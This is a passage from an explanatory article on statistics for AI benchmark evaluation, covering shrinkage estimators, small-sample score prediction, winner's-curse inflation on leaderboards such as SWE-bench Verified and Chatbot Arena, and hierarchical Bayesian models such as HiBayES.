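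The team also tried three sets of text-generation tasks. Empirical Bayes cut the direct estimate's squared error by 55% on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, and by 21% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It did worse than the direct estimate on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The mean squared error, in thousandths, was 1.0 for the direct estimate, 1.6 for empirical Bayes and 19.5 for the regression, or typical errors of about 3, 4 and 14 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues describe the first two as close, which is fair in absolute terms, although the mean squared error was 60% higher for empirical Bayes.

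Most BIG-bench subgroups are large, so there was little noise to remove. Even with known variances, the ideal shrinkage factor would have been about 0.05 and would have reduced squared error by only about 5%. With so little to gain and such a poor regression, a moderate mistake in the factor can add more error than shrinkage removes. Using a factor of 0.23 instead of 0.05 for every score would be enough to produce the observed loss.

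The empirical Bayes intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones. Some of that difference may come from lower coverage rather than greater precision, since their coverage was above 90% on most datasets but did not always reach the intended 95%. A 90% interval is about 16% narrower than a 95% interval. As with the robust intervals described earlier, the coverage guarantee applies only on average across subgroups.

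### A full score from 100 items

Evaluators can also use results from other models. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) set out to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from about 100 items. Their main example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

The method fits an item response theory (IRT) model to the results of earlier AI models that have answered every item. The IRT model predicts the chance that a test-taker solves an item, based on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The method then picks about 100 items to represent clusters of similar ones. A new AI model answers these items, and the method estimates its ability from the answers. The IRT model uses that estimate to predict the chance of success on each item the new model has not tried. Averaging these predictions with the results on the answered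 items gives an IRT estimate of the full score.

The last step mixes this estimate with the raw score on the chosen items:

estimate = (1 − B) × raw score + B × IRT estimate

B = V / (V + b²)

Here V is the noise variance of the raw score, and b is the IRT model's typical error in Maia Polo and colleagues' tests on some of the earlier models. This is the usual shrinkage factor with b² in place of A, the variance of true scores around the target. The target is a prediction for this model, so models with different answers have different targets.

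Suppose a model gets 60% on 100 random items, and the IRT estimate is 66%. The raw score's sampling variance, V, is 24 squared percentage points. If the IRT estimate's error, b, is 3 points, then the weight on that estimate, B, is 24/(24 + 9), or 0.73, and the mixed estimate is 64.4%. Specially chosen items should represent the benchmark better than random ones, so the default setting divides V by four for them, and B falls to 0.40.

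Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. For MMLU, they had results from 395 models and held out a quarter for testing. The average error with 100 items was about 2 points. For a model scoring near 60%, a raw score on 100 random items would typically be off by about 4 points. The error was still 1.9 points when the held-out models were the most recent, released between 30 December 2023 and 18 January 2024.

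That is encouraging, but a recent model may not be much stronger than its predecessors. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause errors, and recommended refitting the method regularly with newer models. The weight is a particular concern because b comes entirely from earlier models. If the IRT model predicts a new system less well than it predicted the old ones, b is too small and the formula shrinks too far.

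The number of earlier models matters too. *tinyBenchmarks* had only 30 for HELM, a suite of varied language tasks. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual items well. AI benchmarks usually have few test-takers and many items, the opposite of human exams.

### When the new model is stronger

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested the concern about stronger models. They compared 11 ways of estimating a full score on 19 benchmarks, each with results from more than 80 models. In the main experiments, they evaluated each new model on only 50 items.

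One set of trials used a random three quarters of the models as the earlier models and tested the methods on the rest. The other used the weakest half as the earlier models and the strongest 30% as the new ones. Each comparison ran 100 times. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
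|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* mixture | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression uses earlier models' results to estimate how answers to the 50 items relate to the full score. For models similar to those earlier ones, it was one of the best methods, and choosing the items carefully added little. For stronger models, its error was about three times that of the raw score, and quadrupling the number of items barely reduced it. More items reduce noise, but most of this error was bias from fitting the regression only to models with lower scores.

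The *tinyBenchmarks* mixture did much better for stronger models, probably because it keeps part of the raw score and because an IRT ability estimate can go above the range of the earlier models. But its error for stronger models was still about the same as the raw score's, so fitting the mixture did not make the estimates noticeably more accurate.

Only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) beat the raw score on average in both sets of trials. It uses earlier models' results to predict which items the new model will solve, then adjusts for the luck of the draw:

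estimate = raw score + share of items untried × (average prediction on untried items − average prediction on tried items)

If the 50 items were easier than the rest, the adjustment lowers the score. If every prediction is ten points too low, the error cancels in the subtraction, so the method does not pull a strong model toward weak ones. For stronger models, though, its advantage was modest, with error about 13% lower than that of the raw score with 50 items and only 2% lower with 200.

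In Zhang and colleagues' averages for similar models, the regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 items, while the raw score had an error of 3.3 points with 100. These results don't support their claim that no method beats a raw score with twice as many items, even for models like these. For stronger models, however, the raw score with twice as many items did beat every method, with an error of 3.1 points compared with 4.0 for AIPW.

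Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern with a newer method on seven of the same benchmarks. The method picks the most informative tenth of the items and fits a more flexible regression. For models similar to those it was trained on, its root-mean-square error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the raw score on a random tenth. When it was trained on the weakest half of the models and used to predict the strongest 30%, the error rose to 11.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the raw score. Training it on the weakest 70% reduced the error only to 8.6 points.

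They also held out whole families of models, such as all of Meta's Llama models or all of the Qwen models, and the method's error stayed at 1.9 points. So the method does not necessarily do worse on a new model from an unfamiliar developer, at least if the model's scores fall within the range of earlier ones. The regression's predictions were too low near the top of the range and too high near the bottom, as expected from shrinkage toward the average of the earlier models.

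The rankings also got worse. For similar models, the method put about 92% of pairs in the right order. When it learned from the weakest half of models and was tested on the strongest 30%, it ordered about 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% for the raw score.

### Agents and very small samples

The obvious remedy is to add more items, but this can be expensive when testing an agent, which works through each task in many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run through 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The study covered eight agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 33 scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work).

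When Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, predictions from a subset of tasks explained up to 90% of the variance in full scores. They explained 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 71% for agents submitted later than all those in the training data. With a random fifth of the agents held out, they explained only 54%, so small numbers of agents probably contribute to the drop, along with new scaffolds.

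Rankings were much more stable. Even with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best way of choosing tasks put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved, and ranking them by their plain average. Bowyer and colleagues found poor rankings, but their test was harder because they ranked only the strongest models, which are closer together, and used predictions from weaker ones. Ndzomga's later submissions included both strong and weak agents, and using a plain average avoids the errors a learned regression can introduce.

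Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, tried even smaller samples. Their method compares the content of a new model's answers with that of earlier models' answers, and predicts the new model's score from the scores of models that answer similarly. On 18 tasks from HELM, with one question per task, the raw score was off by an average of 29 points and the prediction by 14. With eight questions, the raw score was off by 9 points and the prediction by 11. An ensemble built on the method had the lowest error in both cases, at 13 and 7 points.

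An IRT model alone did badly on the same tasks, with an error of about 34 points for either number of questions. Five of the 18 tasks were translation, where answers are not simply right or wrong, which may explain much of the failure. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026), which presents an earlier version of the method, found that IRT was competitive on law, medicine and mathematics but much worse than every other method on translation. In the same paper, a mixture of the raw score and a prediction that included IRT ability was best or nearly best in 14 of 16 settings when whole model families were held out.

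These results are impressive for so few questions, but Helm and colleagues' theory assumes that the new model is a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones, which a frontier release usually isn't. However, according to *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), Cordero Encinar and colleagues showed that a Bayesian method that actively selects items can beat random sampling on stronger models.

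A simple prior fitted to public results can also help, although the evidence is weaker. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) updated a beta prior with at most 31 results from each new evaluation. This gave a prediction error 24.6% lower than always predicting a 50% chance of success. That baseline is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show that the prior improved on the raw score.

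### Choosing what to borrow from

For any single model, a fixed shrinkage factor reduces expected squared error only if the square of the gap between its true score and the target is less than V × (2 − B)/B. With the James–Stein factor in the eight-model example, the gap must be less than about 14 points. A new model with a true score of 85%, in a group that averages 60%, has a gap of 25 points, which is far above that limit.

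An analyst who shrinks many topic scores can use them to check the target. If the regression predicts most topics badly, the gaps between its predictions and the raw scores are larger than noise can explain, so the estimate of A rises and shrinkage weakens. Fogliato and colleagues saw this in image classification. On datasets where accuracy varied widely between subgroups, the regression failed, but empirical Bayes stayed close to the raw scores and performed about as well as they did. An analyst estimating only one full score has only one gap, which could be due to chance, and so has to judge the target by how well it worked for earlier models.

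This safeguard needs a reasonable number of subgroups. In two of Fogliato and colleagues' tests on tabular data, each with fewer than ten subgroups, empirical Bayes did worse than the regression, although both still beat the raw scores. They suggest that having so few subgroups led to poor estimates of the regression and of A.

For a frontier model, it seems safer to borrow from the model's own results on other topics than from weaker models. Fogliato and colleagues found that the regression relied mostly on the model's identity and confidence, and that evaluating each model separately reduced the benefit only slightly. They tested small models, so applying their finding to a frontier model is also an extrapolation, but it requires the topics to be reasonably alike rather than the new model to resemble old ones. They also warn against minimizing average error across all subgroups when only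 a few matter.

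## How much does ranking inflate a leaderboard's top score?

The highest score on a leaderboard is the one most likely to be too high, even if every score is unbiased, because sorting moves lucky models up and unlucky ones down. Statisticians call this upward error the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases, where the company that most overestimates the oil tends to win. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate, as many buyers do with leaderboards.

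On recent AI leaderboards, ranking seems to inflate the top score by between about a tenth of a point and nearly 4 points. The amount depends mainly on the number of items and on how close the leading models are.

### Why the winning score is too high on average

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Call the model with the highest observed score the winner, and the model with the highest true score the best model. The winner's observed score is at least as high as the best model's, and its true score is no higher. The winner's error (observed minus true) is therefore at least as large as the best model's error. The best model's error averages zero, because luck played no part in making it the best, so the winner's error must average zero or more. The proof holds for any shape of the error distribution, whether or not the errors are independent.

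The expected inflation is easiest to calculate when all the models have the same true score and their errors are independent and normal. It then equals the standard error of one score times a factor that depends only on the number of models. The table applies this to models with a true score of 60%.

| Tied models | Inflation in standard errors | Points on a 50-item test | Points on a 500-item test |
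|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 30 | about 2 | about 14 | about 4.5 |

Each extra competitor inflates the top score by less than the one before. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, so halving the inflation takes four times as many items.

Real differences between the models reduce the bias, because luck then decides the winner less often. For three models, the expected inflation is 0.85 standard errors when their true scores are equal, 0.54 when the scores are one standard error apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader spotted an error in their simulation. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases, which greatly overstates how quickly the bias shrinks as the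 true scores move apart.

Shared errors also reduce the inflation, because they don't affect the models' order. Wang's rule of thumb is that they make up about half of a score's sampling variance on a shared test. For eight tied models on 50 items, that would lower the expected inflation from 9.9 points to about 7.

### Resampling the whole leaderboard

These calculations need to know how far apart the true scores are, which nobody does. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation from the leaderboard's own results instead. They start with a table that has one row for each task and one column for each entry, where an entry is a model together with any scaffold it uses. Their method then works as follows:

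1. Draw a random sample of the rows, with replacement. Each row contains every entry's result on that task, so the sample preserves any tendency for entries to fail on the same tasks.
2. Rank all the entries again by their scores in the sample.
3. For each position, take the entry that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the sample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
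5. Scale the average down to the noise level of the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the published score at that position.

The method treats the published scores as if they were the true scores, simulates a leaderboard from them, and measures how far the winner's simulated score exceeds its published one.

Resampling methods of this kind, known as bootstraps, normally draw as many rows as the original data contain. Xu and colleagues draw only about N to the power 0.9 rows when there are N tasks, or 268 for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If two entries have the same true score but one is a point ahead by luck, a full-sized bootstrap treats that point as a real lead and underestimates how closely the two compete. Smaller samples are noisier, so an accidental lead counts for less. The scaling factor in the last step is the square root of the sample size divided by N, or 0.73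 here.

The method assumes that the benchmark's tasks are independent draws from a larger population, that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the set of entries is fixed. It makes no assumption about how the entries' results on a task are related. The main theorem also assumes that entries fall into tiers, with identical true scores within each tier and real gaps between them, which Xu and colleagues call a deliberate idealization. The theorem shows that the bias remaining after correction shrinks faster than 1/√N as the number of tasks, N, grows. But it requires the sample to become a negligible share of the tasks, and 268 out of 500 is more than half, so the empirical tests are better evidence than the theorem for benchmarks of ordinary size.

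### Does the correction work?

In the first test, Xu and colleagues split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks into two random halves, ranked the entries on one half, and checked the selected entries' scores on the other. They repeated this 200 times for each benchmark. The first-place score's mean error on each benchmark, ignoring whether it was too high or too low, averaged 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. For second to fifth place, the correction removed roughly half of the error.

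The 2.38 points overstate the inflation on published leaderboards, because half a benchmark should have about 1.4 times the inflation of a full one. The error in the first-place score fell on 12 of the 14 benchmarks and rose on two. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, so a large bias remained.

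The second test was a simulation, so the true scores were known. Xu and colleagues fitted a model of entry ability and task difficulty to SWE-bench Verified and used it to generate 100 artificial leaderboards, each with 173 entries and 472 tasks. On average, the winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high, and the corrected score was 0.21 points too high. The winner's root-mean-square error fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points. Correcting for selection removes most of the systematic error, but no adjustment for rank can remove the ordinary sampling noise in the winner's score.

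### Inflation on current benchmarks

In a February 2026 snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, two entries tied for first at 79.2%. Both used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, with different scaffolds. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. Because of the tie, Xu and colleagues average the corrections for first and second place, which gives 0.90 points and a corrected score of 78.3%.

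Ranking inflates the top score far less than the simple formula for tied models implies. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of 13 tied and independent entries would be about 3 points too high. The actual inflation is smaller because the entries tend to solve the same tasks and aren't exactly tied.

The order at the top is much less certain than the scores. In the resampled leaderboards, the two leaders took first place 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry took it 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval containing at least 80% of its resampled ranks, and group entries whose intervals all share a rank. By this rule, 13 of the 173 entries are in the top tier. The tier grows to 29 entries with 99% intervals, and shrinks to four if we assume that results on tasks from the same code repository rise and fall together.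 That assumption hardly changes the correction to the top score.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.90 points. Small rises may therefore not reflect real improvement, though the comparison is rough because the previous record was probably inflated too. A paired test of each new leader against the old one would show more directly which rises were real.

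Smaller benchmarks can have much larger corrections, as in these examples from the same audit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Correction (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 0.18 | 1 |
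| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 0.90 | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 0.09 | 2 |

The Retail and Telecom parts of Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases, have the same number of tasks and entries, but the correction for Retail is about 12 times as large. The Telecom leader is well ahead of the others and took first place in 94% of the resamples. Scores near 98% also have little sampling noise. But the Telecom tasks come from only three types of problem. If scores on tasks of the same type rise and fall together, the Telecom correction increases from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Three types are too few for a reliable estimate, so the true figure could easily be between the two.

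Benchmark developers can use the square-root rule to decide how many tasks to include. From the SWE-bench Verified results, Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the expected inflation to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 10,000. Few developers could afford to build that many software tasks, so the top scores on leaderboards of this kind will probably remain inflated.

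### Correcting a position and shrinking a score

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates before choosing between them. An unbiased raw score is right on average for a model with a given true score, but someone reading a leaderboard knows the observed score and wants the true one. If the prior is right, a shrunken estimate is right on average for models with a given observed score, so picking the highest shrunken estimate adds no further bias.

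Xu and colleagues' correction estimates how much luck contributes, on average, to the score at a given rank, whichever entry holds that rank. Shrinkage instead estimates a particular model's true score from its own result.

In the eight-model example, suppose the true scores are normally distributed with the variance estimated earlier, and the errors are independent. The top score would then average about 13 points above the mean, and about 7.5 of those points would be luck. A correction based only on the average for first place would therefore remove 7.5 points. The plug-in shrinkage estimate removes 9.2 points because the actual top score of 76% was 16 points above the mean, which is further than usual.

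Xu and colleagues keep entries in their original order, even if the corrected scores would reverse it, while shrinkage can change the order when some scores are noisier than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label is accurate and reads 50. The other nine have large random errors, and the highest reads 60, but each of those boxes contains 45 coins. Choosing the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50. Subtracting the average inflation of a top-ranked label would give a more realistic estimate of that box's contents, but finding the best box requires adjusting each label for its own noise.

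In the simulation, Xu and colleagues compared their correction with several alternatives, including beta-binomial empirical Bayes. The sample-splitting method in the table estimates the inflation from repeated half-splits and scales that estimate down for the full benchmark.

| Correction | Average error left in the winner's score (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
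| Beta-binomial empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Full-sized bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Xu and colleagues' smaller resamples | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the winner's bias, while the smaller resamples removed 85%. But the two methods had almost the same root-mean-square error for second and third place, so their overall accuracy differed mainly for the winner.

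In theory, shrinkage with the right prior should have removed nearly all of the bias, so the prior was probably wrong. Xu and colleagues fitted a single beta distribution to all 173 entries. A prior that covers both the weakest and the strongest systems is very wide and therefore shrinks scores only slightly, and the winner's score moved by just 0.32 points on average. A smooth, wide prior also can't represent a cluster of entries just behind the leader, which is where the winner's curse is worst. Shrinking toward the average of recent strong entries might have worked better, as might Tweedie's formula, which accounts for how crowded each part of the leaderboard is, but Xu and colleagues tested neither. Their result is evidence against using the whole leaderboard as the prior, but it doesn't show that shrinkage in general is a poor remedy for the winner's curse.

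Their own method overcorrects when one entry is clearly ahead. In a simulation with two models and 500 tasks, true scores of 50.0 and 50.5% produced an average inflation of about 1.2 points, and the correction removed most of it. With true scores of 50 and 60%, the better model nearly always won, and the real inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points on average. With samples of 41 tasks, it subtracted 0.82 points, because small samples make a real lead look like a near tie.

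In the half-split test, the correction increased the error on two benchmarks with clear leaders, Tau2-Bench Telecom and the pooled LiveBench results, but only by 0.2 and 0.4 points. The James–Stein factor from the eight-model example would take about 10 points off a model that scored 85% and whose true score was also 85%. A position correction is therefore safer than James–Stein shrinkage when an exceptional score might reflect a real jump in ability, although it protects less against a fluke.

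The size of the samples remains a judgment call. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place rises from 1.12 points with samples of 268 tasks to 1.91 points with samples of 12. Of the six sizes Xu and colleagues tried, their default gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks, so their inflation estimates are at the low end of what the method can produce.

### Publishing the best of many private variants

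A correction based on published entries can't account for unpublished ones. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and releases only the best result, that selection happens before the leaderboard ranking.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. A lead of 50 points corresponds to winning about 57% of the votes. Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Several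 of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

The size of the boost is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1200. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but their main text gives about 50 points for 20, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original plot merely took the highest of several draws from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, likewise puts the effect for identical variants at about a tenth of the claimed size.

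LMArena's figure is plausible for identical variants. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would be rated about 14 points too high. But developers test variants that aren't identical, and if these differ in quality, picking the best one raises the published rating by more, and part of the gain is real. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because the site helps developers find their best model. The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things. For example, a gain of 50 points in the published rating could consist of 10 points of luck and 40 of real improvement, as judged by the site's voters.

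In a small experiment on the live site, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher rating is exploiting that noise. The intervals were roughly 20 points either way, so publishing the higher rating of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

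Chatbot Arena has an advantage over a fixed benchmark because it keeps collecting new votes, and votes cast after a variant is selected are free of selection bias. If a variant was selected on 3,000 votes and the site pools them with another 3,000, the bias halves. Rerunning a fixed benchmark would not remove any luck a model had with the items, because the items are the same.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April 2026, relies on this advantage. Developers may still test several variants privately, and the site marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its public release. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including publishing every variant's score and limiting private tests, for example to three at a time. Fresh votes should eventually correct the published rating.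 But to judge a preliminary rating, readers would need to know how many variants the developer tried, and the votes don't show that.

### Earlier tests on fresh data

Researchers in image recognition worried about a related problem in the 2010s, when hundreds of teams tuned their models on the same few test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

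These drops are large, but their pattern doesn't fit a winner's curse. If luck or tuning had inflated the best scores, the best models should have fallen furthest, but they fell least. Each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was 1.7 points. The order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that tuning to the old test sets was an unlikely explanation for the drops.

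The winner's curse could not have been large here, because the test sets were so big. The top ImageNet model scored 82.9%, with a 95% interval of only 82.5 to 83.2%. Still, it fell to third on the new images, and the model that had been fourth, with 82.5%, rose to first, although both scored 72.2% there after rounding. The broad ranking was reliable, but it was not possible to tell from the data which of the leaders was best.

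Regression to the mean may also explain part of the drop through the way the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues matched them to the difficulty of the original images using the share of annotators who agreed that an image fitted its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that this share is a noisy measurement, and that matching on it biases the new test set. If the candidate images are worse on average than the originals, an image that seems to match will often be a harder one that an unusually high share of annotators happened to approve. The selection would then have inflated the apparent quality of the images rather than the models' scores.

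Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle provide another check. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and a hidden part decides the final result. In a 2019 meta-analysis of more than a hundred of these competitions, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) similarly found that public and private scores generally move in parallel over the course of a competition, although both can vary considerably.

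## How do hierarchical models combine models, tasks and benchmarks?

Evaluators usually have results for dozens of AI models on many benchmarks, with many combinations of model and benchmark untested. A hierarchical model analyses these results together. It treats the parameters of individual units, such as the abilities of different AI models, as draws from a shared distribution, and it estimates that distribution along with the parameters.

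### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

Suppose four AI models take tests of different lengths, all made of the same kind of item. The simplest analysis, called no pooling, estimates each model's success rate from that model's answers alone. Complete pooling assumes that all four models have the same success rate and combines their answers into a single estimate. Partial pooling lets the success rates differ but treats them as draws from one distribution, so each estimate depends partly on the other models' results.

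| Model | Items | No pooling (%) | Complete pooling (%) | Partial pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 200 | 70 | 66.1 | 69.3 |
| X | 100 | 62 | 66.1 | 62.9 |
| Y | 50 | 54 | 66.1 | 58.7 |
| Z | 10 | 90 | 66.1 | 70.9 |

The estimates in the last column are based on an assumed standard deviation of 8 points for true scores and the usual shrinkage factor, V/(V + A), for each model. W's estimate moves by less than a point because W has 200 results, while Z's moves by 19 points because Z has only ten.

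Complete pooling looks wrong here, because if all four true scores were equal, chance would produce differences this large only about one time in 20. But without any pooling, Z's estimate has a standard error of about 15 points. Partial pooling reduces that to about 8 points, if the 8-point spread among true scores is right.

In practice, analysts usually build the model on log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of percentages. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.1 and 90% has 2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together can never give a success rate above 100%. The model for the four tests is then

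correct answers ~ Binomial(items, p), with log-odds of p = ability

ability ~ Normal(M, A)

A fully Bayesian analysis also gives M and A their own priors. Software then draws thousands of plausible sets of values for all the unknowns. A model's estimated ability is its average over the draws, and its interval covers the middle 95% of the drawn values. Each draw has its own value of A, so the intervals allow for uncertainty about how far to shrink. Morris's formula adds a separate term for that uncertainty.

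### Adding domains and tasks

Most benchmarks have more structure than this. An evaluator might test several models on coding, reasoning and cybersecurity, with several tasks in each domain and repeated attempts at each task. The model can include all of these:

log-odds of success = ability + domain effect + task effect + model-by-domain effect

Suppose a model has an ability of 0.5 in log-odds, which corresponds to a 62% success rate on a typical task. If coding has a domain effect of −0.8, the model's log-odds on a typical coding task fall to −0.3 and its success rate to 43%. If the model is unusually good at coding, with a model-by-domain effect of 0.4, that success rate rises to 52%.

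A hierarchical model gives each kind of effect its own distribution, with its own variance, so it shrinks each kind by a different amount. If domains differ a lot in difficulty, the domain effects stay close to their raw values. The model-by-domain effects shrink nearly to zero if AI models mostly have the same strengths and weaknesses. Claims such as "Model A is better at reasoning and Model B is better at coding" are about model-by-domain effects, and an analyst who compares the two models separately in each domain will find some of these contrasts by chance.

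Task effects also stop the analysis from counting repeated attempts at one task as if they were attempts at different tasks.

### HiBayES

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) turned this approach into a general method and a software package for AI evaluations. Their statistical model nests repeated attempts within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, usually with several language models taking the same tasks. They argue that "flat" models, which ignore this structure, tend to overestimate effects and produce overconfident conclusions.

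HiBayES also compares statistical models using WAIC, a score that estimates how well each one would predict new data. WAIC rewards a close fit to the existing results and penalises flexibility, since a very flexible model can fit noise. The model with the best score may still describe the data poorly.

One of the three worked cases on the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page evaluates a single language model on several benchmarks with different numbers of items. The hierarchical analysis estimates the language model's performance in each domain and overall, without the inflated effects that the institute attributes to t-tests on averaged scores. An unpaired t-test accepts groups of different sizes, so the institute's further claim that uneven sample sizes force users of t-tests to pad or discard data is true only of paired tests.

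Another case compared two language models across subdomains. The hierarchical model and the t-tests gave similar differences, so the hierarchical model's main benefit was a fuller account of the uncertainty.

One analysis used GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents. Four language models attempted tasks of varying difficulty with different levels of reasoning effort, and they solved many tasks either every time or never. A binomial model, in which repeated attempts vary around a common success rate, fits such data badly. A beta-binomial model lets the success rate vary, and it had the best WAIC of the three candidate models. More reasoning effort improved results for some of the language models but not all.

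Luettgau and colleagues say the method gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and contrast this with a rule of thumb that t-tests need at least 20 to 30 per group. They support the claim by citing a statistics textbook. The worked cases can't test the claim because they use public benchmarks on which nobody knows the models' true scores, so they can show that two methods disagree but not which is more accurate. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations and Fogliato and colleagues' tests against full datasets provide better evidence because they compare estimates with something close to the true values.

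Some of the framework's advice on comparing models also needs care. Luettgau and colleagues say that two models differ if their intervals don't overlap and are equivalent if the intervals overlap fully. But for two independent estimates with equal standard errors, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, while the 95% intervals overlap until the gap exceeds 3.9. And full overlap may just mean that neither model answered many items. It is better to calculate the difference between the models in each posterior draw and report an interval for that difference.

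They also say that a hierarchical analysis needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything at once. Estimating everything at once helps only because it shrinks the differences between units, so the protection depends on a good estimate of how much the units really vary.

### When there are few groups

That variance is hard to estimate from a small number of groups, however many items each group has. Even if the true scores were known exactly, a variance calculated from four of them would have a standard error of about 82% of its value. With 40 groups it would be about 23%.

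The 8-point standard deviation in the four-model example was an assumption, and the results provide little evidence for it. The best-fitting value is about 7 points, but the results are only 1.4 times as probable with a standard deviation of 4 points as with one of 16. Raising the standard deviation from 4 to 16 points raises Z's estimate from 67% to 79% and moves W from ahead of Z to well behind it.

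A Bayesian analysis averages over these possibilities, so its estimates depend heavily on the prior for the standard deviation. A uniform prior from 0 to 50 points gives estimates of about 76% for Z and 69% for W. A half-normal prior with a scale of 5 points, which gives a two-thirds chance that the standard deviation is below 5, puts both estimates at about 68%. Neither prior is unreasonable, but switching from the first to the second lowers Z's estimate by 8 points and removes its lead over W.

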